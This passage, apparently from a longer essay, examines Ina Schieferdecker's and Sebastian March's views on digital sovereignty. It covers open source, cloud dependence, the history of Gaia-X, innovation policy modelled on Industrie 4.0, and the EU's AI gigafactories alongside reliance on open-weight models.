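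An open licence permits a city to do these things but doesn't provide the staff to do them. Tom Ritter, deputy director of Schieferdecker's former institute, argues in the interview *If you want digital sovereignty, open source is essential* (Fraunhofer FOKUS) that someone who has the source code but no community, maintenance, security or processes is not yet sovereign. A city might, for instance, install an open source records system and then learn of a security hole in it. Anyone can repair the code, but someone has to understand it, then write, test and install the repair before an attacker gets in. Fraunhofer FOKUS has an interest in the subject because it develops open source software for public administrations and advises them on it, but this warning is unlikely to make its software easier to sell.

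March and Schieferdecker hold that sovereignty is an ability. On that view, a city that uses open code without understanding it gains less than one that also trains people or can hire a capable local company.

Ownership of the code also matters. Dirk Riehle, who writes a column on open source for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, distinguishes in *Open source and digital sovereignty* (Riehle) between community projects, in which many participants hold the rights, and programs owned by a single company. The company publishes its program under an open licence and also sells it under a commercial one. The open licence protects customers against price rises, because they could run the program themselves if the company charged too much. But as sole owner, the company can also put later versions under a closed licence. Customers would keep the old version but have to find someone else to maintain it.

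Riehle adds that a customer has to consider where its data is, as well as who controls the code. If a city runs its e-mail on a closed program in a foreign company's cloud, it has the least sovereignty but, with proper competition, should also pay the least. It gains some control by moving to a cloud under domestic control whose operator publishes the code. It has the most control if it runs community software in a data centre of its choice, but it then pays for the staff and the machines. If it runs an open source program on a foreign cloud, the provider can still cut off the service.

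These cost comparisons assume that the programs are equally good, which Riehle concedes is unrealistic. A city may have to give up some features or service quality to gain control. Commercial suppliers also have an ongoing incentive to make it harder for customers to switch to the open version, for example by adding useful features only to the paid service. To keep the option of leaving, a city therefore has to test it from time to time by exporting its data and running the open version on another machine.

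## How would she reduce dependence on foreign platform and AI providers?

In their 2020 article, Schieferdecker and March call data infrastructure, such as cloud services and data platforms, an essential facility. The term comes from competition law and means something companies need to do business but can't reasonably build themselves. A port is the usual example. If one shipping company owns the only port, it can shut out its rivals, so the law may require it to let them in on fair terms.

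German companies mostly use non-European providers. Schieferdecker and March want the state to strengthen European competitors because economies of scale and network effects put these competitors at a disadvantage. A cloud provider with millions of customers spreads the cost of its data centres among them, and software makers adapt their programs to its service first. A new European provider therefore starts with higher costs per customer and fewer compatible programs.

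Competition law would more often require access to the existing facility than fund a second one. Fair access could lower prices, but the provider would still have to obey a foreign government. The Rat für technologische Souveränität, the expert council attached to the research ministry, cites the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which can require American companies to hand over users' data, even data stored outside the United States. A European competitor would let customers avoid this.

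Buyers still have few European cloud providers to choose from. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 70% of the EU cloud market, according to a study for the European Parliament cited in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The share of European providers has fallen to 13%.

### What became of Gaia-X

To reduce this dependence, Schieferdecker and March backed Gaia-X, which the German government presented in October 2019, the month she joined the ministry. Gaia-X was meant to link existing providers instead of building one giant company. With common interfaces, a customer could store data with one provider, process it with another and leave either. Small providers could then jointly offer some of what a large one offers alone.

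Gaia-X now mainly checks who takes part in a data exchange and whether they follow its rules. Suppose a car parts maker wants to share its carbon emissions figures with a car company. As Gaia-X (2026) explains in its magazine, the parts maker enters its legal name and registration number on a website, and a notary service confirms the number. The parts maker then accepts the terms and signs its details with a private cryptographic key, which shows that it supplied them and that nobody has altered them. A clearing house checks everything and issues a credential that any other participant can verify. The parts maker still needs a cloud service or its own computers for the emissions figures themselves.

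The magazine's June 2026 edition reports more than 200 use cases and more than 600 services in an industry catalogue. Only 14 of those services meet level 3, the strictest level of the Gaia-X label. A use case can be a pilot project that depends on public funding, so the number of use cases doesn't show how many companies would pay to take part.

Outside assessments of Gaia-X are less favourable. In *Europe's big bet on the cloud remains without a data centre*, Soldavini credits it with a solid set of rules and working clearing houses in Italy, Germany, Spain and Japan. But Gaia-X has built no data centre, sells no cloud service and has yet to prove that the market wants its rules. Fraunhofer ISST quotes a report on EU competitiveness that says of Gaia-X and similar alliances that "results are minimal so far".

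Ulrich Ahle, then head of Gaia-X, replied in All About Industries' *Gaia-X Lives* that it was a framework for sharing data, never a "European Amazon", and pointed to projects such as Catena-X, which serves the car industry. That fairly describes what Gaia-X became, but its founders had wanted more. According to El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026), it first gave up the large federated cloud for a common framework for exchanging data. In November 2026, with a new chief executive and European recovery money running out, it also put aside the aim of connecting different data spaces. In 2027 it plans to concentrate on deploying its existing technology and applying it to AI agents. A month before the November change, in El Español's interview *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (2026), Ahle had said that data spaces must be able to survive once public money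 ends.

Common rules make it easier to change providers, which weakens one of the two obstacles that Schieferdecker and March described in 2020. The other obstacle remains because the rules don't reduce what a small provider's data centres cost per customer. Gaia-X also admitted the large American companies, and Soldavini warns that European rules may therefore end up governing services that run in American data centres.

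Public purchasing could do more to help providers grow, since a large contract brings them customers at once. March and Schieferdecker argued in 2021 that the state should use its own demand to promote innovation. The European Commission has since tried this for cloud services. Ströbele Romero reports that it drew up eight sovereignty criteria for a tender and in April 2026 chose four consortia, made up mostly of European providers. A draft EU law would extend the approach to other public bodies through four levels of sovereign cloud. The lowest would be enough for data that is not very sensitive, and the highest would exclude non-European providers.

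### Choosing which dependences to reduce

A government can't strengthen European competitors in every technology, so it has to choose. In a 2023 book chapter, *Technologische Souveränität als Mission?!* ("Technological sovereignty as a mission?!"), Schieferdecker proposes identifying key technologies through indicators, foresight and public participation. Indicators could include patents or the share of imports that come from a single country. Because indicators describe the past, governments also need foresight, the systematic study of possible developments, to assess technologies that barely have a market yet. Public participation adds the views of citizens, whose priorities may differ from those of the companies and researchers who usually advise ministries.

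She gives security and sustainability the same weight as economic benefit, which can change which service is chosen. A cheap foreign cloud service may be the best choice on economic grounds but the worst for a hospital that has to protect patients' data. Equal weight doesn't settle such a case, because someone still has to decide how much extra cost a gain in security is worth. But it does mean that a ministry has to consider security alongside economic benefit from the start.

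Having chosen a technology, the government has five options, which one can illustrate with cloud services:

- **Build on strengths.** Germany could develop software for factories, where its companies know the customers, and let it run on anyone's cloud.
- **Catch up.** It could help European providers build data centres as large and cheap as the American ones.
- **Leap to the next generation.** It could put its money into whatever may replace today's large data centres.
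- **Pool work with partners.** It could share the cost with France or Japan, say, and accept that some of the technology will belong to them.
- **Accept a manageable dependence.** It could go on using an American service, keep the encryption keys in Germany and have a second provider ready.

The last option matters most for the dispute with free traders because it lets a government examine a dependence and decide to leave it alone. Her approach is therefore less expensive than the 2020 article alone suggests, though the cost depends on which dependences count as manageable. A second provider, for example, is a safeguard only if the customer can move its data and programs there in time.

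Support should also change as a technology matures. The Rat für technologische Souveränität makes the same recommendation in more detail in its 2025 paper. Early research is usually done by small scientific communities that share their results freely, so the state should fund basic work. Later, companies gain more from each advance and share less, and public support should aim at products, larger-scale production and markets. For example, a quantum computer might need a university grant early on and a first customer when it is nearly finished.

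Finally, Schieferdecker wants the state to end support when necessary. Her own examples show why this is hard. Extreme ultraviolet lithography needed about thirty years to reach the market, and a strict review after fifteen might have stopped it. March and Schieferdecker also cite mRNA technology, which researchers first developed for cancer treatment and which later produced a Covid-19 vaccine. A ministry that waits for such successes will also support many projects that fail. It would need to agree in advance on signs of technical progress, because sales come too late to be a useful test.

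Germany still lacked much of this in 2025. The Rat, which the BMBF set up in 2021, named four problems in 2025. Germany competes with the leading powers for the same key technologies but has no programmes of comparable size. It gives short-term grants where it needs strategic investment. It does little to support interdisciplinary work, where disruptive innovations arise. And it has no coordinated, properly funded process for spotting new key technologies early. The last problem concerns the first step of Schieferdecker's method. She led the responsible department until 2023, so the finding reflects partly on her ministry's work, although many of the decisions involved other ministries and parliament.

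### Why sovereignty is not a mission

The question in the chapter's title refers to Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London who wants governments to organise innovation policy around missions. A mission is an ambitious goal that people can recognise when they reach it, like the American moon landing. The government sets the goal, and companies and researchers from many fields look for ways to achieve it.

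Schieferdecker and Mazzucato both favour coordinating research, education, standards and regulation. March and Schieferdecker also cite Mazzucato's work when they argue that the state may have to create markets as well as correct them. But Schieferdecker sees sovereignty as a permanent task. She and March had already written in 2021 that it is not a well-defined goal that a country achieves and then abandons. Technologies age, competitors catch up, and research has to start long before anyone knows its uses. March and Schieferdecker call the two approaches complementary. For instance, a government could run a mission to make a city's transport climate-neutral and separately maintain the knowledge of batteries, sensors and software on which that mission and later ones depend.

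Unlike a mission with a deadline, a permanent task has no set date on which voters can judge it and no natural end to its budget, which makes it more attractive to companies that want permanent subsidies. Schieferdecker worries about this kind of capture, in which incumbent firms steer a policy towards their own interests. Several parts of her method would work against it. With good indicators, officials can check a company's claims against figures that the company did not supply. Public participation gives a say to people who don't benefit from the subsidy. Above all, a ministry can treat sovereignty as permanent and still put an end date on each programme, so that a company has to make its case again.

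Gaia-X shows how capture can happen even without a large subsidy to one firm. In the AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, an insider defends the decision to let non-European companies join, which competition law required. The insider thinks the mistake was letting lobbies inside and outside the association remove or weaken the requirements. The insider has a reason to blame others for the disappointing results, but the account fits Soldavini's observation that hundreds of members with different interests slowed the project and lowered its ambitions. More participation alone would not have solved this problem, since many participants helped cause it. The association also needed someone with the authority to keep the original requirements.

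### Industrie 4.0 as a model

The main success story in these texts is Industrie 4.0, a German programme for connecting machines, products and people in factories. For example, if a machine signals that a part is wearing out, the factory's planning system might send the next orders to another machine. The federal government announced the programme in 2011 on the advice of a group of scientists and business people. A working group made detailed recommendations in 2013, and three industry associations founded a platform to help carry them out.

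The research and economics ministries funded research on production technology, software, microelectronics and security. They also supported test centres, help for smaller companies, training, and common reference models for exchanging data between machines from different makers. Germany worked with other European countries and with Japan, Korea, China and Mexico. The 2023 chapter describes this as a policy of building on strengths, in which planners deliberately started from what German companies already did well, which was making production machinery and the small computers inside machines.

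March and Schieferdecker conclude in the 2021 paper that Germany "has managed to achieve technological sovereignty in manufacturing". They point out that manufacturing still contributed almost 20% of GDP, more than twice as much as in France or Britain. Germany was the world's second-largest exporter of machinery and had the third-largest share of patent applications related to Industrie 4.0 at the European Patent Office. (The 28% of GDP in the 2020 article is for industry, a broader category, so the two figures do not show a decline.)

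These figures show that Germany was strong in manufacturing, which it already was before 2011, but they don't show what the programme added. Measuring that would require comparing companies that took part with similar ones that did not, or German factories with those of a country that had the same strengths but no such programme. March and Schieferdecker also mention that other countries started their own programmes, which shows that the idea was popular. They were working for one of the two ministries that funded Industrie 4.0, so they had a reason to see it as a success.

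They acknowledge several limits, including that many small and medium-sized companies had yet to adopt the technology and that manufacturing was becoming one link in a longer chain that included data and services. They present Gaia-X, which uses an architecture that Industrie 4.0 had helped to develop, as a "straightforward extension" of the programme into data and services. The extension turned out to be much harder than the original programme. German companies already sold machines all over the world when Industrie 4.0 began, while European cloud providers were small even at home, so a policy of building on existing strengths could achieve less in cloud computing.

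### AI models

AI raises the same difficulty. The 2020 article starts from Germany's national AI strategy, which the federal government adopted in November 2018 with a planned €3 billion up to 2025. The plans included research centres, at least 100 new professorships and help in bringing results to companies. These measures train people who can understand, test and adapt AI, which fits the idea of sovereignty as an ability. But they don't by themselves give companies another provider of leading models.

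Schieferdecker's more recent writing on AI includes work on its use of resources. In a chapter on "sustainable intelligence", she proposes a research agenda for AI that consumes less and serves society. The abstract repeats an estimate that the computing needed each day to train large models would exceed the world's capacity by 2025–2026. That estimate was too pessimistic, since developers were still training new large models in late 2026. In a paper based on a 2024 keynote, she proposes a five-star scale for judging the sustainability of an AI system and examines what data exists for measuring it. This work bears indirectly on dependence on providers, because customers have to rely on the company that runs a model to disclose how much electricity it uses.

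Schieferdecker has commented only briefly in public on a wider European alternative. In April 2025, Schieferdecker (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that a reception of the German Informatics Society would be a good opportunity to discuss digital sovereignty and EuroStack, a plan for European digital infrastructure. The post shows that she was interested in the plan, but not that she endorsed it. She also announced that she was preparing for a panel at a congress on the state and public administration that June.

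Her five options help in judging what the EU is doing now. In February 2025 the Commission announced AI gigafactories, very large data centres in which European developers could train models to rival the best American and Chinese ones. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that seven were planned, for about €30 billion. The policy began as an effort to catch up, but in September 2026, while the tender was still open, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe did not have to develop the most advanced models to gain the most value from them. According to Ströbele Romero, von der Leyen now emphasises industrial AI trained on high-quality data from European companies.

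That is close to the thinking behind Industrie 4.0, and it is attractive for the same reason. A German machine builder has years of data on how its machines fail that a general AI company lacks. The change of course also followed advice from the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who holds a leading post at Siemens. His experience is relevant, but Siemens would probably benefit from the policy, so Schieferdecker's concern about incumbents would be a reason to seek other advice as well.

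If Europe builds its industrial AI on foreign models, the dependence has to be manageable. Open-weight models help because anyone can download and run them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. A three-month delay may hardly matter for predicting when a machine will fail, but it could matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have the newer model.

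A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer's government stops further exports. It can also train the model on its own data without sending that data abroad. But the company needs computers powerful enough to run the model, and it depends on the developer for a better version. The gigafactories could supply some of the computing power even if nobody in Europe trained a leading model in them. The Rat für technologische Souveränität warns that regions that duplicate each other's capacity can end up with too much, especially in fields with large economies of scale. The EU would therefore need to know how much computing power its companies will buy before building all seven gigafactories.
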